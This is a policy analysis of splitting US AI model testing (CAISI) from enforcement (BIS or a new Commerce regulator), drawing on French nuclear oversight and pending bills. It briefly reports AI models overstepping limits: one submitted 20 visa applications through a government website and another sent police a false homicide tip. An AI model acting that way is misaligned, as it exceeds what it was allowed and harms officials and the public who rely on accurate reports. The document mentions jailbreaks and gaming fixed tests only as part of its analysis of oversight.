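# Splitting AI Evaluation and AI Enforcement Between CAISI and a Federal Regulator

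## What CAISI can do and who can enforce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US government's main group of AI model testers. Its staff measure what advanced AI systems can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and write guidance on how to run such tests. They cannot make a company do anything. Commerce also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, the rules on which American goods and technology may go abroad and to whom. BIS can demand records, refuse licenses and fine companies, but it does not have CAISI's testers.

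To regulate advanced AI, the federal government must either connect CAISI's evaluations to an agency that can enforce rules or build one agency that can do both. Three bills before Congress would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Until a bill like these passes, the government tests American companies' unreleased models largely at the companies' invitation.

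### Three names in three years

The center began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced it in November 2023, the same week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. She put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory agency that calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and publishes standards that industry mostly follows by choice. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency updated in September 2026, lists its AI work as research, testing, guidelines, standards and best practices, and does not include enforcement.

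Companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their major models before and after release, and later that year it ran joint pre-release tests with its British counterpart.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its work stayed mostly the same. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the center remained in NIST, kept evaluating models and writing guidelines, and was to seek voluntary agreements with developers, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it the new task of representing the United States against foreign regulation of American technology that his department considers burdensome.

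In autumn 2026, the center was given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The older name, CAISI, is still more common.

CAISI's position within the government is less clear than it used to be. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes the center as an independent division of Commerce but also mentions a "parent institute" whose head is also the center's acting director. That institute is almost certainly NIST, so the center remains in Commerce and very probably under NIST.

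In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. A law that assigned a duty to "the Director of CAISI" would therefore give it to a small unit that has no permanent director and has bosses in both Commerce and the White House.

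### What the testers do

A model evaluation is an experiment in which testers give a model tasks and score the results. The tasks might include finding the flaw in a program, breaking into a practice network, or answering questions from a virology lab. Testers try several ways of prompting the model and give it tools, because a model that fails under careless testing may succeed for a determined user. They also try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. The result is a measurement with some uncertainty, which they can compare with the scores of older models or human experts.

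The score alone is not enough to decide whether a company should release the model. Somebody has to set risk criteria, meaning the tests and capability levels that mark a model as dangerous enough to need action, and somebody has to have the authority to act. CAISI can help a great deal with the criteria, but it has no authority to act on them.

CAISI still produces a substantial amount of work. Its news page at NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and earlier DeepSeek tests. The page also includes guidance on the statistics of evaluations and a review of how practitioners handle AI systems after deployment. The center has a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. It also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluation when the government buys AI. Procurement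 is one of the few places where a bad CAISI result could cost a company money without any new law, though CAISI would only supply the score and the buyer would make the decision.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has open weights, so anyone can download and run the trained model, and CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to evaluate it. An unreleased model from an American company sits on the company's own servers, and CAISI sees only what the company chooses to show. CAISI gets access to these models through testing agreements, which it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and with OpenAI and Anthropic earlier. The awkward result is that CAISI needs consent to examine the most capable American models before release but not to examine a Chinese open model.

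Four powers are missing:

- Subpoena. CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over documents, internal test results or a particular version of a model.
- Inspection. Its staff cannot enter a laboratory or data center to check what a company has told them.
- Orders. It cannot require a company to delay, change or withdraw a model.
- Penalties. It cannot fine anyone for refusing, or for misleading its testers.

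After the World Trade Center collapsed, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST investigate building failures, enter the site and subpoena evidence. NIST's recommendations are not binding, and other bodies write and enforce building codes. Congress could give NIST similar investigative powers for AI without making it a regulator.

### What BIS and the Secretary can compel

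BIS draws most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, Commerce decides which items need a license before they leave the country. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. BIS can add a foreign company to its Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to sell that company the items BIS specifies. It can also notify a single American company by letter, without public rulemaking, that a named product now needs a license. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips. If BIS expects an imminent violation, it can issue a temporary denial order that cuts off a company's export privileges, initially for up to 180 days.

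Subpoenas, inspections of books and shipments, and penalties back up these tools. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violators face criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

All of this depends on a foreign connection. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to customers in Ohio exports nothing. BIS came closest to controlling models themselves in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule would not have covered a purely domestic release, and BIS announced four months later that it would rescind it.

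Commerce has had to use a different statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to learn what companies are doing domestically. Section 705 lets the President, and Commerce by delegation, require companies to supply information about the industries that support national defense. BIS has long used it for industrial surveys. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) extended this practice to AI by directing Commerce to collect reports from companies that train very large models.

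Biden's order defined "very large" with a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which legal duties apply. For most models, the threshold was 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a bit over a third of the threshold.

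A training compute threshold is practical for a regulator because a company can calculate the figure before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check it from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained. But the amount of compute used is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the rule took effect. Even with the rule in place, Section 705 would only let the government gather information, not hold back a model. Violators face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The section is also temporary. Its 2018 renewal ran to September 30, 2025, so a design that relies on it depends on Congress continuing to extend it.

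The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is stronger, but it too is directed at foreign threats. Once the President declares an emergency over such a threat, the executive can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In January 2021, Trump used the Act to direct Commerce toward customer verification, which would require cloud providers to establish who is renting their computing power. (It is often called KYC, after the "know your customer" duty on banks.) The reason for it is that a developer who cannot buy advanced chips can rent them by the hour, and the provider may see only an account name and a means of payment. A rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would require American providers to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment source and internet addresses, and to report those who train large models that could assist cyberattacks.

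The Secretary can use the same emergency law to ban technology supplied by foreign adversaries. In June 2024, BIS used this power to prohibit Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States. This is the closest Commerce comes to having a power to remove software from the American market, and it applied because the supplier was Russian. None of these powers covers a dangerous model that an American company releases to American customers.

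### One department, or several

The director of NIST and the head of BIS are both under secretaries of Commerce and report to the Secretary, who would settle disputes between them. Testing and enforcement can therefore be split within one department, and part of that split would need no new law. The Secretary could instruct BIS today to consider CAISI's findings whenever it decides on an export license.

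Having one Secretary over both agencies is also a drawback, because a Secretary who wants a trade deal, or an investment from a particular company, can pressure the evaluators and the enforcers at the same time. If the enforcing agency is in another department, no single Secretary controls both. But then two cabinet departments have to agree on access to confidential results, and a president or Congress has to settle who yields when they disagree.

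The current arrangement already runs across several departments, but neither CAISI nor BIS does the deciding.

### Who decides today

The main document is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that assesses cyber capabilities. Commerce, through the director of NIST, consults on the design of that process but has no named role in the designation itself. For the designation, the NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and the Pentagon. The order does not mention CAISI, although Reuters reported in October that it plays a part in the testing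 framework.

The rest is voluntary for developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and it can help choose those partners. This period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. Because the designation depends on cyber capability, a model that raised concerns only about its biological capabilities would not qualify.

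It is hard to judge from outside how this works in practice. The administration had finalized the framework by August 3, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Some well-informed observers think the practice is stricter than the text. Hashim and colleagues wrote that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. This is plausible, because a company that depends on the federal government for contracts and export licenses has reasons to accept a request it could legally refuse. But this kind of pressure varies with the company and the current politics, and an evaluator has no legal requirement to cite when a company declines.

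On September 29 the administration presented another executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not, so even the voluntary arrangements do not cover the same companies.

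On October 4, Trump announced a body to oversee the effort, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its three other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. None of the four is from Commerce, which is odd because Commerce has both the testers and the export enforcers.

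The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord, while Michael builds a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The meeting did not take up new laws or rules. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

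The Force's leaders responded to an incident that same month by demanding that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and declared that the process "is not optional". Anthropic had discovered that one of its test models had sent 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, none of which the department processed, and Philadelphia police had reported a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) noted that the leaders' statement left the penalties and the means of enforcement unclear. Officials need a statute, a regulation or a contract to create a legal duty, and the Force cited only a memorandum of understanding with the companies.

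In early December the Force added dates to the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each of the six companies has now promised. By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its own external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the five commitments gives CAISI or BIS a role.

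### What binds a company and what does not

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Force on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | CAISI and each company | Voluntary; a company can decline to sign |
| Model reviews under the June 2026 order | NSA, with other agencies | Voluntary; the order disclaims any licensing power |
| September accord and its December and January deadlines | Super Intelligence Force | Voluntary pledges |
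| October demand for incident reports | Super Intelligence Force | "Not optional" in the Force's words; no stated penalty |
| Export controls | BIS | Binding, with license denials, fines and prison |
| Defense Production Act surveys | BIS | Binding while the authority is in force; information only |
| Criminal law on hacking and fraud | Justice Department | Binding on everyone |

The June order does bind the government. It set deadlines for federal agencies to strengthen their own cyber defenses and directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors bring those cases under criminal statutes that long predate the order.

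The voluntary rows could still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company for deceiving consumers, so a developer that advertises an outside audit and never commissions one might face a case for false advertising. A company would not break that law if it made no such public claim, or if it hired its auditor on time and then released a dangerous model anyway.

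## Deciding which functions to separate

Splitting testing from enforcement takes more than one decision, because a regulator of advanced AI has at least six jobs and whoever drafts the law has to assign each one. In *NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination*, the law professors Camacho and Glicksman (2020) compare two American environmental statutes and recommend assessing the division of authority function by function.

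| Function | The work | What it needs from the other functions |
|---|---|---|
| Define coverage | Write the compute threshold, or another test, that brings a company under the law | Evaluation results, to check that the threshold catches the risky models |
| Collect information | Obtain training reports, internal test results and access to models | A definition of who must report, and a list of what the testers need |
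| Evaluate models | Run tests and state the results with their uncertainty | Access to the right version of the model, and criteria to test against |
| Decide what to do | Allow, delay or restrict a model | The evaluation, and a sense of how sure the testers are |
| Punish violations | Fine or prosecute a company that broke a duty | A clear rule, and evidence that will hold up in court |
| Revise the criteria | Update the tests and danger levels as models improve | The testers' experience, and a record of past decisions |

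Punishment is fairly easy to separate from the other functions. Freeman and Rossi (2012) give the example of workplace safety in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a law review article on why Congress so often gives one problem to several agencies. One agency writes and enforces the safety standards, and a separate commission judges alleged violations. Congress wanted the commission to be impartial, so close coordination between the two would mostly do harm. An AI law could copy this arrangement without losing much, because a tribunal that fines a company for last year's false report doesn't need to work closely with the testers.

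Collecting information and evaluating models are much harder to separate, because testers find out what information they need by testing. Suppose a model does unexpectedly well at finding software flaws. CAISI's staff will want the version without safeguards, then the company's own results, then perhaps the logs of one particular run. If only BIS can demand those things, every request must go through its lawyers before reaching the company, which may then object. A few such requests could use up the 30-day review window in the June 2026 order. Congress could instead let CAISI demand information but not punish anyone, which is roughly the power NIST already has when it investigates a building collapse.

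The testers also have to help define coverage and revise the criteria, since they are the first to notice when a test has become too easy. But a danger level is partly a policy choice. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, even if the statute is neutral. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop some of the most important methods with the companies, using measurements the companies supply. Khan accepts that some industry input is unavoidable but asks for published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body. Without those protections, Congress could put a political decision in a technical appendix, where the companies have the most influence.

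### Candor, politics and scarce skill

The usual case for a separate tester begins with the idea that companies may be more candid with a body that cannot fine them. A company may show that body its worst results, and an engineer who suspects a safeguard is weak may ask it for help. French nuclear oversight offers some support for this idea. Fugit and Piednoir (2023), in *Les conséquences d'une éventuelle réorganisation de l'ASN et de l'IRSN*, a study for the French parliament's science office, concluded that safety depends on operators sharing their doubts with the people who oversee them.

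French operators did this, however, under a regulator with real power over them. In October 2021 experts at EDF, the French electricity company, found unexpected cracks in the safety pipes of a reactor at Civaux, and the company then shut down a dozen reactors. EDF's safety branch also runs a database of about 10,000 incidents a year and reports some 500 of them to the regulator under criteria the regulator has set. Trust probably helped, but so did a legal duty to report.

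A promise of leniency is also hard to keep. If CAISI passes everything to BIS, company lawyers will treat a conversation with CAISI as a conversation with BIS. If it passes on nothing, BIS has to act without the evidence. (Accident investigators face the same conflict and have worked out rules for it.)

Companies can also ignore a tester that has no power. OpenAI's framework would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory before the release of the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan calls this closer to advisory than mandatory and notes that it would constrain companies least when the testers were most overloaded. The company would still have to publish the findings and its response, and might face liability afterwards. Khan finds that workable for most risks but not for a catastrophe,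 which a lawsuit cannot undo. Khan would replace the automatic permission to release after a missed deadline with a time-limited extension.

Advocates also expect separation to keep measurement apart from politics. The Red Book, a 1983 National Research Council report, is the classic work on how federal agencies judge chemicals and other health hazards. It distinguishes risk assessment, which describes the likely harm as accurately as the science allows, from risk management, which weighs that harm against other effects and chooses a policy. Its *Recommendations* chapter advises agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct. If people believe, even wrongly, that economic or political concerns have shaped the science, the assessment loses credibility and the decision may lose legitimacy.

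The committee surveyed the agencies and found no clear evidence that political influence on assessments depended on how separate the staffs were. It opposed moving the assessors to an outside body, which a bill then before the House would have done, because assessors and decision-makers need to talk. Assessors have to know which policies are under consideration to estimate their effects, and decision-makers have to hear how good the evidence is and which assumptions the result depends on most.

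A similar problem arises in AI evaluation. If a model breaks into a practice network in 3 of 100 attempts, somebody has to decide whether to report that it "can" do so. An official who reads only the headline may never learn that the answer depended on that decision, or that the model might have succeeded 30 times with better tools.

The committee preferred procedures to new organizations. It recommended that an agency write down its assessment before deciding, keep the scientific findings separate from the policy judgments, and have outside scientists review the document. Their review would not bind the agency, but the agency would have to discuss important criticisms in public, and a company or citizen might use a poor answer in court. In an emergency, the agency could act first and promptly submit its assessment for review. A decade later, D. Warner North reminded readers in the National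 Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that most of the recommendations concerned how to summarize the science for decision-makers.

The Red Book's advice against moving people doesn't fit CAISI well. In 1983 the assessors already worked inside the regulators, and the committee was deciding whether to take them out. CAISI's testers work outside any regulator, so moving them in would cause the disruption. The committee also found that the basic problem was how little anyone knew about the hazards, and that reorganization would not produce the missing data. That finding applies better to CAISI, and Khan says much the same about AI. Nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI systems are speeding up AI research, and reorganizing agencies will not produce one.

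The most practical argument for separation is that it uses the skills CAISI already has, since a second testing team would compete with CAISI's for the same few people. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers (companies that train models above a compute threshold set by law), so one government team might be able to do all the evaluations.

But an enforcing agency with no technical staff may misread the testers' findings. It will tend either to copy their conclusion or to discount it when a company's experts object. The French regulator had its own technical staff even when a separate institute advised it. In 2023 it was handling 74% of its 40 current safety reviews entirely in-house. BIS would need at least a few people who could rerun a test or spot a weak one, which reduces the savings from separation.

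Two agencies can also blame each other. After a harmful release, CAISI could say it had warned BIS, and BIS could say the warning was too vague to act on. Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may "muddy lines of executive accountability". Freeman and Rossi write that some members of Congress like divided authority because it lets them take credit and spread blame.

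Agencies usually try to manage such problems with a memorandum of understanding, which courts generally cannot enforce. Freeman and Rossi describe one that nine federal agencies signed in 2006 to speed up permits for power lines on federal land. It had little effect, and applicants kept going from agency to agency. Its 2009 replacement named lead agencies for each kind of project, set timelines and required a single record of the decision. A memorandum between CAISI and BIS would need at least that much detail.

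Despite these costs, Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies is generally the solution. Congress rarely merges agencies, a president cannot do it alone on any large scale, and a merger may only move the dispute inside one agency. Their main example is the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed activities from more than forty agencies and still had disputes over who handled drug trafficking. Biber (2012), replying to their article, expects the choice between combining decisions and splitting them up to recur.

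The political obstacle is smaller for AI than for food safety or banking. Those fields had old agencies supported by loyal committees and industries, whereas no federal agency yet has a general power over AI models to give up.

### France puts its experts and its regulator together

For about two decades France had a separate expert institute for nuclear safety, the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN). It did research and analyzed the operators' safety files. The regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), made the decisions.

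In early 2023 the French government announced that it wanted to merge the nuclear regulator, ASN, with the institute IRSN. That year's nuclear law did not include the merger, and a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, later removed the article creating the combined authority from a new bill. Parliament nevertheless passed the merger in May 2024. The combined authority, the ASNR, opened on January 1, 2025 and took over ASN's work and nearly all of IRSN's, according to ASNR (2026). During the preparations, a speaker told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the plan was to bring together 1,600 institute employees and 500 officials from the regulator.

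Fugit and Piednoir gave the case for merging in July 2023. France was planning new reactors, small experimental designs and longer lives for its old plants, all of which needed specialists who were in short supply. A single employer could offer them better careers and would need only one computing department and one personnel office. State auditors had also described relations between the institute and the regulator as a "permanent tension". That last reason was weak by 2023, because the auditors had since noted improvement and a researcher told Fugit and Piednoir that the tension had gone.

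France's nuclear regulator, ASN, and its expert institute, IRSN, were never very separate. ASN's president sat on IRSN's board, and engineers from both bodies worked together on individual projects. The regulator was also formally the more independent of the two, which might surprise an outsider. ASN was an independent authority, while IRSN answered to five ministries, so putting the experts in a separate organization had not removed them from politics.

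The *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, a paper by the CGT trade union, opposed the merger in principle, arguing that the person who makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that precedes it. ASN's president replied, in a report published by the Sénat, that only the regulator's board made decisions and that the board was entirely separate from the staff involved in the expert work.

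The staff then objected to how the new authority proposed to make this separation. Its president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, explained the dispute at a parliamentary hearing recorded in OPECST's *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2025). The first draft of the internal rules mentioned "orders" for expertise six times, as if the experts were suppliers and the case officers their customers. Under the revised rules, the lead expert and the case coordinator discuss each request and exchange information throughout. Experts can also raise safety concerns that nobody asked them about.

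The authority will in principle publish expert opinions at the same time as its decisions, with exceptions where earlier publication makes more sense. Fugit and Piednoir had recommended simultaneous publication to ease tensions. But outsiders who see the experts' opinion only on the day of the decision cannot use it to argue for a different decision.

Early assessments of the merger come mostly from the authority itself. In *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, its director general, Gupta (2026), reported that work had continued without a break and that a single crisis center was running. He also acknowledged that the core technical departments had not yet reorganized 14 months after the merger, and that a scientific council required by law did not yet exist. By July, ASNR (2026) described itself as fully operational. Foreign regulators will review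 it in 2027, which should be a better test.

In October 2026 the authority sought an outside firm to check EDF's environmental impact study for two new reactors at Gravelines (La Lettre, *L'ASNR cherche un appui technique sur le dossier des EPR2 de Gravelines*, 2026). The tender suggests that a merged agency will still buy some of its advice, though it isn't a sign of decline, since ASN also had a budget for outside expertise before the merger.

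France's merger of its testers and its regulator has not stopped their work so far, but it is unknown whether their decisions have improved. Fugit and Piednoir themselves expected a merged body to make no progress at first, or even get slightly worse, and wanted the change finished before the new reactor projects reached their busy phase. An American merger during a series of frontier model releases would have no such quiet period.

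### What Congress separated in 1974

When Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission, it separated promotion from regulation, not testing from enforcement. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed the plants. Critics said it could not police an industry it was trying to build up. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, gave research and development to a new energy agency (later part of the Department of Energy), and gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

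The new regulator had its own engineers, inspectors and research office, so one agency still handled both technical assessment and decision-making. A standing committee of outside experts, older than the regulator, reviews major license applications and publishes its advice.

Commerce has the conflict of interest that Congress addressed in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. CAISI tests American models, but it also promotes American technology by defending it against foreign regulation. Moving enforcement to another agency would not resolve this conflict. Following the 1974 example would mean first moving CAISI's advocacy work to another part of the department.

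Several French officials and experts also told Fugit and Piednoir that the American regulator worked like an auditor with a closed list of requirements, which could make operators passive. The two did not visit the United States and admitted that this picture was probably simplified. Still, the risk is real for AI, because a company could train its model to pass a fixed list of tests.

### Four models

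A designer can connect CAISI to an enforcing agency in four main ways. Freeman and Rossi rank existing consultation laws by how heavily they burden the deciding agency, and their examples are useful for designing all of these arrangements except a full merger.

In the lightest arrangement, the testers only advise. The enforcing agency may, or must, consult them, but it makes its own decision. American pesticide law says that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies when it registers a product. This arrangement is quick to set up and keeps the testers out of most lawsuits. How much the advice matters depends on the rest of the law. Under the Endangered Species Act, wildlife agencies formally only advise, yet their opinions can work almost like a veto, because the Act forbids federal agencies to jeopardize a protected species and a court may overturn a decision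 that ignores the advice. CAISI's advice could gain similar weight if an AI law forbade the release of models above a certain danger level, but without such a duty it may have little effect.

Congress could instead require the enforcer to respond to the evaluator's findings. When EPA writes pesticide regulations, it must publish any comments that the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services submit within 30 days, along with its response. Hydropower law is stricter. The licensing commission must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with the law and publicly explains why. A duty to respond makes it harder for officials to suppress a finding or claim later that they misunderstood it. For AI, part of the exchange would have to stay secret, since a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon is dangerous. The enforcer could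 publish a summary and send the rest to an inspector general or a congressional committee.

Binding technical determinations go further. CAISI would settle a defined question, such as whether a model meets a published risk criterion, and the enforcing agency would have to accept its answer. Nuclear waste law has a similar arrangement, in which EPA sets limits on radioactive releases and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses repositories consistently with them. The enforcing agency could no longer ignore CAISI's findings, but CAISI would find it much harder to assure companies that its tests can't hurt them. Companies would bring lawyers to evaluations and lobby over test design, and CAISI may lose much of the candor from companies that justified having a separate body.

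The remaining model is a single agency that separates testing from enforcement internally, as in France. Testers and investigators share an employer, so a tester can get a company's records by asking a colleague. The statute or the agency's rules have to require the separation, because otherwise a director under pressure can edit an inconvenient result before anyone outside sees it. At a minimum, the head of testing needs the right to sign the evaluation, publish it or send it to Congress, and open an inquiry that the enforcement side did not request.

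Bills before Congress differ on which of these approaches to use, and a law can combine them. For example, it could require the enforcer to accept CAISI's measurements but only to respond to the remedies CAISI recommends. One reason for this split is that testers know better than anyone whether a model can break into a network but have no special knowledge of the consequences of a three-month delay.

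## Who would do what under the bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed at least six ways to divide these jobs, and none relies on BIS. The proposals differ most on CAISI's role. One bill would let CAISI order companies to limit how fast their models improve. Another would bar any government from regulating an activity using information about it that a company voluntarily gave CAISI. A third bill does not mention CAISI.

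None of these proposals is law, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire. With little time left, the sponsors will probably have to start again. Hashim and colleagues write that Democrats will retake Congress in January. For now, the drafts matter mainly as designs that lawmakers can copy next year.

### Six proposals and their stages

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft runs 269 pages and also covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the parts that concern Commerce, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, and introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER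 Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, to which it was referred on July 23.

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to another release on Targeted News Service. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is a Utah Republican, so SAFE is the only one of these three newest bills with sponsors from both parties.

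H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law as a voluntary testing center. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated June 22, is a replacement text for that bill. S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would give the testing to the Department of Energy. Neither bill would create a new regulator in Commerce.

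Several of the bills depend on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses to check a developer's safety measures. The FRONTIER row below describes the July text.

| Bill | Stage in December 2026 | What it covers, and who sets that | Who tests | Who decides about a dangerous model | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June; FRONTIER replaced its Commerce parts | Congress, by company revenue | IVOs that CAISI licenses; CAISI also runs evaluations | A court, if an attorney general asks | Federal and state attorneys general, in court |
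| FRONTIER Act | July text in House committee; Trahan's revision out since November | Congress, by compute, revenue and spending; an Under Secretary can raise the thresholds | IVOs that the Under Secretary licenses | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Federal and state attorneys general, in court |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 | Advanced AI models | IVOs | The government, before release | The government can withhold approval |
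| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from December | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | The Secretary of Commerce; CAISI can also limit the pace of development | Civil penalties, plus liability for harm to outsiders |
| H.R. 9363 | House Science Committee substitute from June | CAISI, with other agencies | CAISI, by voluntary agreement | No one; CAISI may publish its results | No one |
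| S. 2938 | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Congress, by compute | Department of Energy | Release depends on taking part in the tests | Fines of at least $1 million a day |

### How a licensed auditor would work

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the most detailed plan for IVOs. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework describing how they find, measure and limit catastrophic risks. Every year an outside auditor, who needs no license, would check whether the company had followed its framework. The very largest developers, probably much the same handful that Khan counted, would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. A company that fully followed a weak framework would pass the audit but should fail the IVO's assessment.

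To get a license, an IVO would submit its tests, its methods, its procedure for recommending corrections and the qualifications of its staff. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Each assessment would then run on a fixed timetable:

1. The company gives the IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If it limits that access in any important way, the IVO describes the limits in its report.
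2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and to the company at the same time.
3. Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections.
4. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
5. By day 30, the company sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report.

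Sending the report to both at once is sensible, because a company that officially saw it first could press for changes. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check another IVO's findings.

The plan is weaker after day 30. The July text sets fines for refusing access, missing a report and misleading the Under Secretary, but its list of punishable violations does not clearly include rejecting the IVO's advice. It also directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close the gap, depending on what the rules require.

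IVOs would also have to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, because the July text defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but testing can't determine how to weigh that against faster drug research or cheaper software for millions of people. This weighing is risk management, which the Red Book recommended keeping distinct from risk assessment, and a private firm would do both. The Under Secretary would have some control over the weighing, mostly by approving the firm's methods in advance.

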